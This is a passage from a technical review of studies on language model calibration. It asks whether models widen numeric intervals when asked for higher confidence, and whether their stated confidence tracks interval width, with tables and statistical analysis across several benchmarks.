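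The researchers could have calculated a single correlation in two other ways. They could have averaged the interval lengths at each confidence level and correlated the five averages with the five levels. Correlations based on five points vary widely by chance, so it is very unlikely that all twelve would have fallen within 0.012 of zero. Or they could have calculated a correlation for each question and averaged those. That would avoid the problem of scale, and a result near zero would be strong evidence that the models ignored the confidence level.

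The FinQA results make this second possibility less likely. GPT-4o-mini's hit rate with the plain prompt rose from 17.0% at the 60% level to 21.1% at the 95% level. With 3,262 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The model seems to have widened at least some of its intervals, which should have produced a visibly positive average if the researchers had compared intervals only within the same question, but they report −0.0019. The model could have moved its intervals closer to the truth without widening them, but it is hard to see why asking for more confidence would have that effect.

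### What the flat hit rates add

Hit rates avoid the problem of scale because each question counts as one hit or one miss, whether its answer is 5 or 5 million. So hit rates are better evidence than the correlation is that the requested level had little effect on the two models' intervals.

GPT-4o-mini's intervals on the medical questions had a hit rate between 59.8% and 60.6% at all five confidence levels. If its errors were normally distributed, making its 60% intervals just 10% wider would have raised their hit rate from about 60% to 65%, and making them 2.33 times as wide would have raised it to 95%. Under this assumption, the widths can hardly have changed across the five levels.

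But errors on exam questions probably don't follow a normal curve, because a model may get some answers exactly right and others completely wrong. Suppose a model gets 60% of the answers exactly right and gives each as a single point, whatever the requested level. On the other 40%, its best guess is wrong by a factor of ten, and its intervals extend 17% either side of that guess at the 60% level and 39% at the 95% level. Those intervals widen by the right ratio for a normal curve but never come near the true answer, so the hit rate is 60% at every level. The intervals on the missed questions are far too narrow, but they do widen with the requested level, and the model's hit rates would look just like GPT-4o-mini's.

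Bahaj and colleagues ran other experiments that help show how well this description fits. In one, they merged several of GPT-4o-mini's intervals for the same question into one larger interval. The table gives the average hit rates.

| Questions | Single interval | Three merged, same level | Nine merged, mixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 18% | 34% | 55% |
| Medical | 60% | 71% | 82% |
| MMLU | 68% | 76% | 85% |

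Merging raised the medical hit rate by 21 points. It would have gained little if every miss had been far from the truth. For about half of the medical questions that a single interval missed, the truth lay within the range of the model's repeated answers. Wider intervals would therefore have caught many more answers, and the flat hit rates suggest that the model didn't widen them much. However, the researchers don't give the widths of the merged intervals, and one extreme answer among nine can make a merged interval enormous. Some of the gain may therefore have come from ranges far wider than any sensible 95% interval.

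In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini did no better when it was given three of its earlier intervals for a question and either chose the best or proposed a new one. Its choices did about as well as the original intervals, and its new proposals did worse. On the medical questions, the new proposals had a hit rate of 51%, while mechanically merging three intervals gave 71%. A careful forecaster who sees three conflicting answers should become less certain and widen the range. Bahaj and colleagues point out that people, unlike the model, do better when they can use other people's answers.

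The researchers also tried adding hints to the prompt. Each hint was a randomly generated range near the true answer, which might or might not contain it, introduced by a phrase such as "I vaguely remember the answer is". The hints had a large effect on FinQA, where they raised GPT-4o-mini's hit rate with the plain prompt from 18% to between 45% and 50%. The researchers warn that this improvement may not be valid, because the hints reveal roughly where the answer is. But that makes the hints useful for testing responsiveness, because if a model starts from a range near the truth, its intervals should contain the true answer more often as it widens them.

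GPT-4o-mini's hit rate again hardly moved. With a hint beginning "I think the answer should be", it was 50.0% at the 60% level and 50.7% at the 95% level. GPT-3.5-turbo's hit rate changed a little more. With a hint attributed to a textbook, its hit rate on FinQA rose at every step, from 35.7% at the 60% level to 36.6, 38.8, 39.3 and 41.0% at the 95% level. On the medical questions it rose from 55.5% to 59.4% without falling at any step. The corresponding correlations were 0.0046 and 0.0063, no different from those in settings where the hit rate didn't rise.

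The percentage in the prompt therefore seems to have had a small effect in some settings and no detectable effect in most. Increases of four or five points fall far short of 35, so these two models failed to produce intervals that matched the requested levels. We don't know how much the models widened their intervals. The researchers had five answers at each of five levels for 6,926 questions, enough to compare the 95% and 60% intervals for each question directly, but they don't report that comparison.

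## Do newer models widen their intervals when more confidence is requested?

Bahaj and colleagues left open whether their two models widened their intervals, and by how much. Two later experiments also varied the requested confidence level. One, from October 2025, used GPT-4o-mini again, along with other small models. The other, from April 2026, used much stronger models, which widened their intervals at higher levels, but not enough.

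### Intervals in powers of ten

*LLMs are Overconfident*, a paper by four Stanford researchers, introduces FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so the correct answer, 13, means about $10^{13}$, or ten trillion, pennies. The researchers asked each model 500 such questions and requested 90, 95, 99 and 99.8% intervals, whose bounds also had to be whole exponents. An interval of "11 to 14" has a width of 3, which means a factor of 1,000 on every question. This largely removes the problem of scale that made the pooled correlation uninformative.

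On average across the models, the 99% intervals contained the right power of ten only about 65% of the time. Coverage was roughly the same at every requested confidence level. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, including two sets of intervals that the researchers calculated, one from the model's token probabilities and one by adding a fixed margin to the bounds the model wrote. The interval score is the width plus a penalty for missing, so lower is better.

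| Requested level | Coverage, written intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, written intervals | Score, token probabilities | Score, fixed margin added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

With 500 questions, each coverage figure has a standard error of about two points, so the dip at 95% may well be due to chance. A calibrated model's coverage would have risen by nine points from the first row to the last.

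The other two commercial models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of xAI's Grok. The exact version is unclear because the experiment description lists Grok-3-mini, while the table of scores lists Grok-4 Fast.

Whole-number bounds can hide widening. Suppose a model answers in powers of ten, its best guess is exactly 6, and its uncertainty follows a normal curve on that scale. The next table shows how far its interval should extend on either side for standard deviations of one power of ten and half a power of ten.

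| Requested level | Half-width, spread of 1 | Rounded | Half-width, spread of 0.5 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 2 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 99.8% | 3.09 | 3 | 1.55 | 2 |

With a spread of 1, the model should write "4 to 8" at both 90% and 95%, and "3 to 9" at both 99% and 99.8%. With a spread of 0.5, it should write "5 to 7" at 90%, 95% and 99%. So a model that follows the requested level perfectly but underestimates its uncertainty could appear to ignore the level.

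Rounding can't explain why coverage is so low, though. If a spread of 1 is correct, the interval "4 to 8" catches every true value from 3.5 to 8.5, because those values round to powers between 4 and 8. Its coverage is about 99%, well above the 90% requested. Rounding also hides less of any widening if the model's best guesses often fall between whole powers, because some bounds then round outwards as the confidence level rises, and the average width still grows. The researchers don't report average widths, which would have settled the matter.

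Their interval scores offer a rough substitute. Each power of ten by which an interval misses adds a penalty of 20 at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level. If GPT-4o-mini's intervals were about 2 powers of ten wide on average, its average miss works out to 1.30 powers of ten at 90% and 1.18 at 99%, counting hits as zero. Moving both bounds out by one power of ten would have shortened every miss by one. Since 37% of the 90% intervals missed, that would have lowered the average by 0.37, but it fell by only 0.12. By the same calculation, the average miss grew slightly for the other two models, from 1.45 to 1.60 for Claude and from 1.35 to 1.58 for Grok. Assuming a width of 0 or 4 changes these figures by about 0.1 at most.

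A few enormous misses can dominate such averages, so the small differences mean little. But the scores don't suggest that any of the three models moved its bounds outwards by a full power of ten. Their written intervals probably changed very little between 90% and 99%, either because the models ignored the percentage or because rounding removed the change.

Intervals derived from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities had much better coverage than the intervals it wrote. At the 90% level, though, they scored worse (33.3 against 27.9, where lower is better) despite missing far less often. Unless their misses were much larger, they must have been more than five powers of ten wider on average. It is therefore doubtful that the token probabilities capture the model's uncertainty more fully than its written intervals do.

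The fixed margin also did better than the token probabilities at every level. It came from *conformal prediction*, a method that corrects intervals using past errors. The researchers measured how far the model's intervals missed on a separate set of questions with known answers, then extended every new interval by the amount that would have covered the required share of those answers. The token probabilities had the disadvantage of using no known answers, but they should still have been able to compete with a single margin for all questions if they were good at identifying which questions needed wide intervals. Both kinds of interval widen by calculation, so neither is evidence that the model responds to the requested percentage.

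### The perception tunnel

The Stanford researchers suggest that coverage stays flat because a model uses only part of its own uncertainty when it answers, an idea they call the *perception tunnel*. Suppose a model's knowledge of next month's temperature in Pittsburgh is a normal curve centred on 70°F with a standard deviation of 10°F. In each answer, the model uses one randomly positioned slice of that curve, containing a fixed share $b$ of the total probability, and treats that slice as the whole curve.

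Suppose $b$ is 0.65, so each slice holds 65% of the full curve's probability. One slice might run from the 10th to the 75th percentile of the full curve, which is 57 to 77°F. When asked for a 90% interval, the model cuts 5% of the slice's probability off each end and answers "59 to 76". On the next attempt, the slice might run from the 30th to the 95th percentile, and the answer would be "66 to 84". Both intervals contain 90% of their slice, which is 58.5% of the full probability.

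The general result takes one subtraction. Let $s$ be the share of the full probability that lies below the slice, and $c$ the requested level. The share below the lower bound is then $s + b(1-c)/2$, and the share below the upper bound is $s + b(1+c)/2$. The difference between them is $bc$. If the full curve correctly describes how often each value occurs,

$$\text{coverage} = b \times c$$

As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage approaches $b$. GPT-4o-mini's 64% coverage at the 99% level suggests a $b$ of about 0.65, which predicts coverage of 58% at the 90% level and 61% at 95%. The actual figures were 63% and 59%. Sampling error could account for the differences, but the data would fit equally well if the model ignored the requested percentage. Under the tunnel explanation, coverage would rise by only about six points between the 90% and 99% levels, so it is hard to tell the two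 explanations apart using FermiEval.

The tunnel would also make widths respond less to the requested confidence level. A slice from the middle of a normal curve has no long tails, so its values are almost equally likely and interval width grows roughly in proportion to the level. A 99% interval would then be only about 10% wider than a 90% one, compared with 57% wider for the full normal curve.

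The researchers also suggest that such a slice could come from the reasoning a model often writes before it gives its bounds. Each assumption in that reasoning removes some uncertainty. Once the model has assumed an area for Pennsylvania, its interval for the number of pennies may reflect only the remaining uncertainty. Another attempt might assume a different area and produce a different, equally narrow interval.

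The 2025 study by Bahaj and colleagues is a harder test of the tunnel because it requested confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The share $b$ may differ between questions, but it can't depend on the requested level, so coverage should rise by a factor of 95/60, or 1.58, from the lowest level to the highest, whatever $b$ is. The table applies that factor to GPT-4o-mini's hit rates with the plain prompt.

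| Questions | Hit rate at 60% | Predicted hit rate at 95% | Actual hit rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 17.0% | 26.9% | 21.1% |
| Medical | 60.4% | 95.6% | 60.3% |
| MMLU | 68.9% | 109.1% | 67.1% |

The prediction fails for all three collections. It is impossible for MMLU, because a slice can hold at most all of the probability, so coverage at the 60% level should never exceed 60%. The largest rise across all twelve combinations of model, prompt and collection was a factor of 1.24.

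The tunnel explanation doesn't fit the medical results even if we suppose, as before, that GPT-4o-mini could answer 60% of the questions exactly. Its intervals on the other 40% would then have to miss almost every time, even at the 95% level, so its full curve would be badly wrong on those questions. The tunnel explanation assumes that the full curve is correct and the model uses only part of it.

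The idea that the slice lies at a random position does better. If it does, merging several intervals for the same question should raise coverage, because each interval comes from a different part of the curve. For $n$ intervals at the same level, the expected coverage of the merged interval is

$$bc + (1-b)\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The same fraction appeared in the memory-sampling model of Hansson and colleagues, and it equals one half for three intervals. Dividing GPT-4o-mini's average hit rates by the average requested level of 79% gives a $b$ of 0.76 for the medical questions and 0.86 for MMLU. The formula then predicts hit rates of 72% and 75% for three merged intervals, and Bahaj and colleagues found 71% and 76%. On FinQA the formula predicts 57% and the actual rate was 34%, but the model probably never saw the financial reports, so it is unlikely to have had a correct full curve.

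The two close matches may be luck, especially since these values of $b$ come from hit rates that didn't rise with the confidence level, though the tunnel requires them to. Still, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers seem to have varied about as much as the tunnel predicts. The tunnel fails mainly in assuming that the model takes the requested share of whatever slice it sees. The model's intervals seem to have covered a similar share of the slice whether the requested confidence was 60% or 95%.

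The Stanford researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, repeated questioning would recover the correct interval even if $b$ is unknown. For a 90% interval, one would ask the same question many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. The researchers don't report trying this on a model. The proof assumes that the model follows the requested level perfectly within each slice, which GPT-4o-mini didn't appear to do.

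### Forecasts by stronger models

Qin and Andriushchenko built QuantSightBench from news articles. Its 1,000 questions ask for numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the world's 2025 silver supply shortfall. To keep models from remembering the answers, they chose 11 whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main experiment, each model could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90% interval.

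None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% of answers above 100,000.

The researchers then requested 80, 90 and 95% intervals from GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This time the models got background information with each question but couldn't search for more. All three gave wider intervals at higher levels, but their coverage was always below the requested level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

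The caption to the graph of these results says the intervals widen "appropriately", but the main text says they don't widen enough. The growing shortfall supports the main text. The graph shows the widths without giving numbers, which makes it hard to compare them with the normal curve, where a 95% interval is 1.53 times as wide as an 80% one.

The interval scores are some further evidence that the widening was substantial. Qin and Andriushchenko calculate the score on logarithms, so that questions with very large answers don't dominate it. The penalty for each unit of a miss is 10 at the 80% level and 40 at the 95% level, so a model that repeated its 80% intervals at 95% would score worse. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 instead scored better at higher levels. For their scores to improve between 80% and 95% despite wider intervals and a larger penalty, their average miss had to shrink to less than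 a quarter of what it was at 80%. This assumes that the researchers adjusted the penalty to each level, as their formula requires. With a fixed penalty, a better score would still mean that the misses shrank, but not necessarily by that much.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores got worse at higher confidence levels. The researchers take this as a sign that it widens its intervals less efficiently, but the scores alone don't show that. Scores at different levels measure performance on different tasks, and a moderate increase is normal. Even a perfect forecaster's expected score would worsen from about 3.5 standard deviations at the 80% level to 4.7 at the 95% level if the errors were normally distributed.

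Qin and Andriushchenko separately compared a prompt that requested an interval without a percentage to the same prompt with a 90% level added. The table shows the results.

| Model | Coverage, no level stated | Coverage, 90% stated | Score, no level stated | Score, 90% stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.24% | 75.33% | 11.44 | 7.32 |
| Opus 4.6 | 66.99% | 73.60% | 10.71 | 7.00 |

Stating the confidence level raised coverage by about seven percentage points for both models. If their errors were normally distributed, intervals about 15% wider would produce this gain, but GPT-5.4 would have needed intervals 64% wider to raise its coverage from 68% to 90%.

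The two models may have responded to the number 90, or the mention of a probability may have made them more cautious. Asking for a 60% interval would help distinguish these explanations. With no level stated, the models' intervals already contain the answer about two-thirds of the time, so a model that took the number literally should narrow them, while one that had only become more cautious would widen them.

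These results are better than those for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Bahaj and colleagues used questions with fixed answers and requested confidence levels as low as 60%. Qin and Andriushchenko used forecasting questions, supplied background information, and requested levels of at least 80%. QuantSightBench didn't test either of the older models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from progress in the models rather than from the questions and prompts.

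### Later experiments at a single level

No known study compares interval widths at different requested confidence levels for models released since QuantSightBench. Other studies from 2026 requested intervals at only one level, so they can't show whether models widen their intervals when more confidence is requested. They do help clarify how far we can infer widths from hit rates, which was a problem in the earlier evidence.

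Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 95% intervals for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%, with Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and GPT-5.2 at 20.0%. Similar models had far higher coverage on QuantSightBench, even though the requested confidence level was lower.

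The prompt wording may be part of the problem. One of the prompts asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". A model could take this as a request for a survey's sampling error, which is small when thousands of people took part, however little the model knows about the result. If so, a test at several confidence levels might find that the widths exactly follow the multipliers for a normal distribution, because the model is applying a textbook formula. Its intervals would widen as more confidence was requested, but they wouldn't measure the model's own uncertainty.

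Hobor and colleagues also found that having the models reason more before answering led to relatively wider intervals but didn't significantly improve coverage. *Predictive Credit* (2026), a study of forecasts of experimental results, found a similar pattern with 80% intervals. Giving the forecaster more information about the experiment widened the intervals by about 21% on average, while coverage stayed near 50%. In another part of the study, the average width of intervals for accuracy doubled from 4.63 to 9.37 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%.

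Average width can therefore double while the hit rate barely changes. A few questions may get most of the extra width, or the intervals that miss may be too far from the truth for the extra width to reach it, as in the earlier example of guesses wrong by a factor of ten. So FermiEval's flat hit rates are weaker evidence of flat widths than they first appear.

In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which models analyse data to estimate causes and effects, twelve models gave 95% intervals. By contrast, 72% of the intervals that missed here were well centred but too narrow. Widening such intervals would capture many more of the true values, so a hit rate that stayed flat as the requested confidence rose would be good evidence that the widths had hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's misses on medical questions seem to have been closer to this kind, since merging nine of its intervals captured about half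 of the correct answers that a single interval missed.

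## Does the confidence a model reports follow the width of an interval?

In all of these experiments, the prompt set the confidence level and the model chose the width. Michael and colleagues reversed this in LifeEval, a test of guessing a person's age at death, where the prompt sets the margin and the model reports its confidence. People are more realistic when they judge a given interval than when they produce their own, so a model that ignores "95%" in a prompt might still report a higher probability for a wider margin.

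### Guessing an age at death

A typical LifeEval question has the model predict the age at death of an American man who has lived at least 25 years, and state how certain it is that its answer is within 5 years of the true value. The model reasons from its knowledge of the population before it answers. Other questions vary the sex, the starting age and the margin.

The number of questions, 808, equals the number of combinations of two sexes, four margins and 101 starting ages. If the researchers built the set that way, each person appears once with every margin, so differences between people can't distort the effect of width. The margins are all in years, which avoids the scale problem that spoiled the pooled correlation.

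The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, given their sex and the age they have already reached. $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. A margin of one year covers three possible ages at death, and a margin of 20 years covers 41.

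The researchers tested eleven models, all released in 2025 or earlier. Five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the researchers call the other six chat models. Both groups guessed well. The best possible guesses would have an average 56.8% chance of falling within the margin, compared with 54.2% for the reasoning models' guesses and 52.8% for the chat models'. Any large difference in calibration between the groups must therefore come from the confidence they reported.

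With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points when it should have risen by 82. Both averages could come from one distribution, with 34% of its probability on three ages and 80% on 41 ages, but its peak would be implausibly sharp for a human lifespan.

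### The hard-easy effect

The *hard-easy effect* is the tendency to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues also found signs of it in their other tests. GPT-4o got 36% of a set of logic questions right with an average confidence of 86%, and 93% of a set of reading questions right with an average confidence of 79%. The researchers built LifeEval because those two sets differ in much more than difficulty.

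*Overconfidence* is the reported confidence minus the true probability, and *difficulty* is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve. A regression coefficient measures the effect as the number of points overconfidence rises when difficulty rises by one point.

Suppose a model always makes the best guess, and its confidence rises by $b$ points for each point of true probability. When a question becomes one point harder, the true probability falls by one point and confidence falls by $b$, so overconfidence grows by the difference:

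$$\text{hard-easy coefficient} = 1 - b$$

A coefficient of 0 means confidence follows difficulty exactly, and a coefficient of 1 means confidence doesn't change at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.168, which corresponds to a rise of about 83 points in confidence for every 100 points of true probability. The chat models averaged 0.732, or a rise of about 27 points. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, so it reported about the same confidence, 80% on average, whether the question was easy or hard.

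The correlation between reported confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Correlation measures how consistently confidence rises with the true probability, but not how far it rises, so both the correlation and the coefficient are needed. For example, a model whose confidence rose linearly with the true probability, but only from 49% to 51%, would have a correlation of 1 and a coefficient close to 1.

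The table lists the models from the most responsive to the least. The last two columns concern memorisation of the life tables.

| Model | Type | Average confidence | Hard-easy coefficient | Answers with strong signs of recalled tables | Coefficient for answers with no such signs (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 57.2% | 0.053 | 71.5% | 0.053 (45) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 53.4% | 0.092 | 71.0% | 0.080 (35) |
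| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.1% | 0.177 (692) |
| o3 | reasoning | 54.1% | 0.189 | 50.1% | 0.412 (36) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 63.6% | 0.192 | 34.9% | 0.238 (261) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.3% | 0.264 (483) |
| GPT-4o | chat | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0.0% | 0.598 (706) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.7% | 0.768 (709) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | chat | 72.0% | 0.874 | 7.5% | 0.875 (238) |
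| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 59.9% | 0.941 | 9.9% | 0.896 (252) |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0.0% | 0.990 (731) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaves like a reasoning model here. Without it, the average for the chat models would be 0.84.

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. Random noise can't be the main cause in LifeEval, because the life tables fix the difficulty of each question, and errors that were too high as often as too low would largely cancel out in the average for each margin. But average confidence was far too high at a margin of one year and too low at 20 years, as if the models started from a default figure and adjusted it too little.

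The prompt's wording may have encouraged this. It asks for the probability that the true age "falls in the range", but it also twice describes confidence as the probability that the answer is correct. A model that used only the second description could reasonably give the same figure for every margin. The reasoning models received the same prompt and mostly avoided this problem.

In the study by Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's hit rates barely changed with the requested level. LifeEval didn't include that model, but it did include the larger GPT-4o, whose confidence moved by about 40 points for every 100 it should have. We can't tell whether the difference is due to the larger model or the different kind of question, because nobody appears to have given the same model both tests.

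### Could the models have memorised the life tables?

The life tables are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning in every answer for signs of this. It found strong evidence that the model had used specific values from the tables in 22.3% of answers, weak evidence in 26.9% and none in 50.7%.

Three of the five reasoning models showed strong evidence in at least half of their answers. Their low coefficients may therefore come from recalling a table well and then doing some addition. To do this, a model must still work out that a wider margin covers more of the table, but it doesn't need any sense of its own uncertainty.

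Claude Sonnet 3.7's results are the best evidence that recall isn't the whole explanation. Only one of its 751 answers showed strong signs of recalled values, yet its coefficient was 0.180, and it was 0.177 on the 692 answers with no signs of recall. The coefficient for o3 more than doubled when the researchers removed suspect answers, but only 36 answers remained. The averages hardly changed, at 0.197 for the reasoning models and 0.728 for the chat models.

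The check is limited because a model can have memorized the tables without quoting them, and because one Claude model judged its own answers as well as those of two others. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 also show how hard it is to separate reasoning from recall. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, but R1's coefficient is 0.053 and V3's is 0.782. Training in reasoning could have taught R1 to reason about probability, or it could have given R1 more room to write out what it had memorized.

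Even a perfect score on LifeEval would not show that a model can estimate how large the gaps in its own knowledge are. Most of the uncertainty about a stranger's age at death comes from the variation in human lifespans, which anyone can look up, whereas uncertainty about the length of the Nile comes from what the model doesn't know.

### Confidence in a best guess

A best-guess test addresses those gaps more directly by comparing the relative widths of a model's intervals with the confidence it separately reports in its best guesses. The correlation across questions should be negative, with wider intervals going with lower confidence.

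No known study has measured the correlation between stated confidence and interval width in language models, though the literature is large and one may exist. Hobor and colleagues asked for a best estimate with each 95% interval, but they did not ask how likely each estimate was to be close, which the test would also require.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, came closer to testing this. In December 2023 they showed 39 photographs from Japan to GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, two early models that could read images. They asked questions such as how many lamps or pieces of sushi a photograph showed, and had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100%. For six of the counting questions, they also used separate prompts to ask for a mean with a standard deviation and for a 95% interval.

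The paper plots accuracy against the relative standard deviation. It doesn't compare the confidence ratings with the interval widths, although it could have. Because it used only six questions, it treats the results as a proof of concept and draws no conclusions from them.

All ten printed intervals miss the correct count. For a photograph of five octopuses, GPT-4V answered "1" with 100% confidence and gave an interval from 1 to 1. A best-guess test predicts this combination of zero width and complete confidence, even though the answer was wrong. For a photograph of 23 lamps, GPT-4V gave a mean of 24 with a standard deviation of 3, which implies a 95% interval of about 18 to 30. When asked for the interval directly, it answered "12 to 22". The two ranges are similarly wide, but their centres differ by seven lamps, more than twice the stated standard deviation.

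*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that asks human experts for the lowest and highest plausible values, then for their confidence that the interval contains the true value. Because the experts choose the range freely, their confidence in it can't replace a separate rating of the best guess.

### A few favourite numbers

If someone runs a best-guess test, the correlation may be weak even for a model that has a reasonable sense of its uncertainty, because models use the confidence scale coarsely. Dai (2026), in *Rescaling Confidence*, asked six models to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 after each answer to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported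 100 on 68% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 reported 95 on 42%.

This would weaken a correlation even if confidence depended entirely on relative width. Suppose a model reports 100 for the 68% of questions on which its intervals are relatively narrowest, and one lower number for the rest. If the logarithms of the relative widths are normally distributed, their correlation with the reported confidence is about −0.77 instead of −1. If the model reports 100 for the narrowest 90%, the correlation is about −0.58. Smaller models may report 100 about that often. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

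So clustering can reduce the correlation considerably, but it can't by itself bring it close to zero. Dai also found that the clustered reports still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has a 74% to 88% chance of having the higher confidence, depending on the model (counting ties as half).

The choice of scale makes some difference. All six models' confidence reports separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. When Dai raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the reports crowded even closer to the top instead of spreading over the new range, and they became less informative.

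Clustering also depends on the questions. Dai's six models got 68 to 81% of the answers right, so frequent reports of 95 or 100 aren't always unreasonable. LifeEval's questions are openly uncertain, and only 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence reports there were multiples of 5%. Among the chat models' reports, 91% were multiples of 5%. Rounding to the nearest 5% has little effect on its own, since probabilities that range from 10% to 92% would still follow the margin closely.

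### Differences between models

Models also differ in how much confidence they report. In LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 50%, although their guesses were almost equally good.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) found a similar spread among newer models. Six models had to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders. Average confidence ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. Each model's confidence had a standard deviation of only 5 to 13 points, and its correlation with being right ranged from −0.27 to 0.12.

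The study used just three texts, so there was little reason for a model's confidence to vary much, and the results can't show how these models would behave across hundreds of different questions. A model whose confidence is nearly constant can still produce a strong correlation, contrary to what Lee argues, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the variation. But when the real differences are only a few points, rounding and chance can easily hide them.

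These habits are a particular problem if a researcher pools answers from several models. Suppose one model reports about 88% whatever the question, and another about 62%. The pooled answers will show the expected negative correlation between confidence and width if the second model tends to give wider intervals, and a positive correlation if the first does. Either correlation only reflects which model gave each answer.

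Confidence is also a poor guide to which answers other models would agree with. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls for qualities such as sentiment and clarity. About 30% of the scores had a confidence of exactly 0.80. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.52. It fell to 0.48 when both models reported confidence at or above their own medians, and to 0.33 under the strictest definition of high confidence. Because these scores have no correct answers, the study shows that confidence doesn't identify agreement, which is a weaker finding than showing that it doesn't identify errors.

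### Confidence that adds up to more than 100%

The probability of a range is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. If a model gives a 40% chance that next month's high will be between 54 and 70°F and a 40% chance that it will be between 70 and 86°F, it should give an 80% chance that the high will be between 54 and 86°F. A model's confidence grows correctly with the width of the range only if its probabilities add up this way.

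Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether models' confidences add up correctly on multiple-choice questions. They measured the confidence of six open-weight models in each of the four options in turn. Because exactly one option is right, the four confidences should total 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. A total of 315% is an average of 79% per option.

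When the same options appeared as the user's answers, the totals fell to between about 135% and 243%. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias in a smaller experiment, stating a percentage 11 points higher for answers presented as its own.

This test was artificial, since the prompts attributed answers to the models that they would often not have chosen. But it suggests that ratings might also rise in a best-guess test, where the model rates its own answer. An equal increase on every question wouldn't change the correlation with width, but an increase that pushed most ratings towards 100% would shrink the differences in ratings between well-known and poorly known quantities.

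A clear overall trend can exist even when the correlation across individual questions is weak. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared the confidence that older models stated with the confidence implied by their token probabilities. The correlation was low across individual answers but, in all but one case, much higher when the answers were grouped into ten bins. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so with 100 answers per bin, a correlation of 0.2 across individual answers would typically rise to about 0.9 across the ten averages. The higher figure shows that a trend exists, but someone reading a single answer can rely only on the weaker correlation.

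## What could a low correlation mean?

Bahaj and colleagues gave two explanations for their near-zero correlation: the models don't understand confidence, or they can't adjust it on instruction. At least four others are possible, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Widths for the same question as the level rises | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| The statistic hides real widening | rise | hit rates rise too, unless the misses are far from the truth |
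| The model doesn't grasp what a confidence level means | stay flat | reported confidence doesn't follow width either, and the intervals stay wrong when the prompt supplies the whole distribution |
| The model grasps it but doesn't act on the instruction | stay flat | reported confidence rises with width, and the intervals are right when the prompt supplies the distribution |
| The model underestimates the tails of its distribution | rise too little | coverage falls further short at higher levels |
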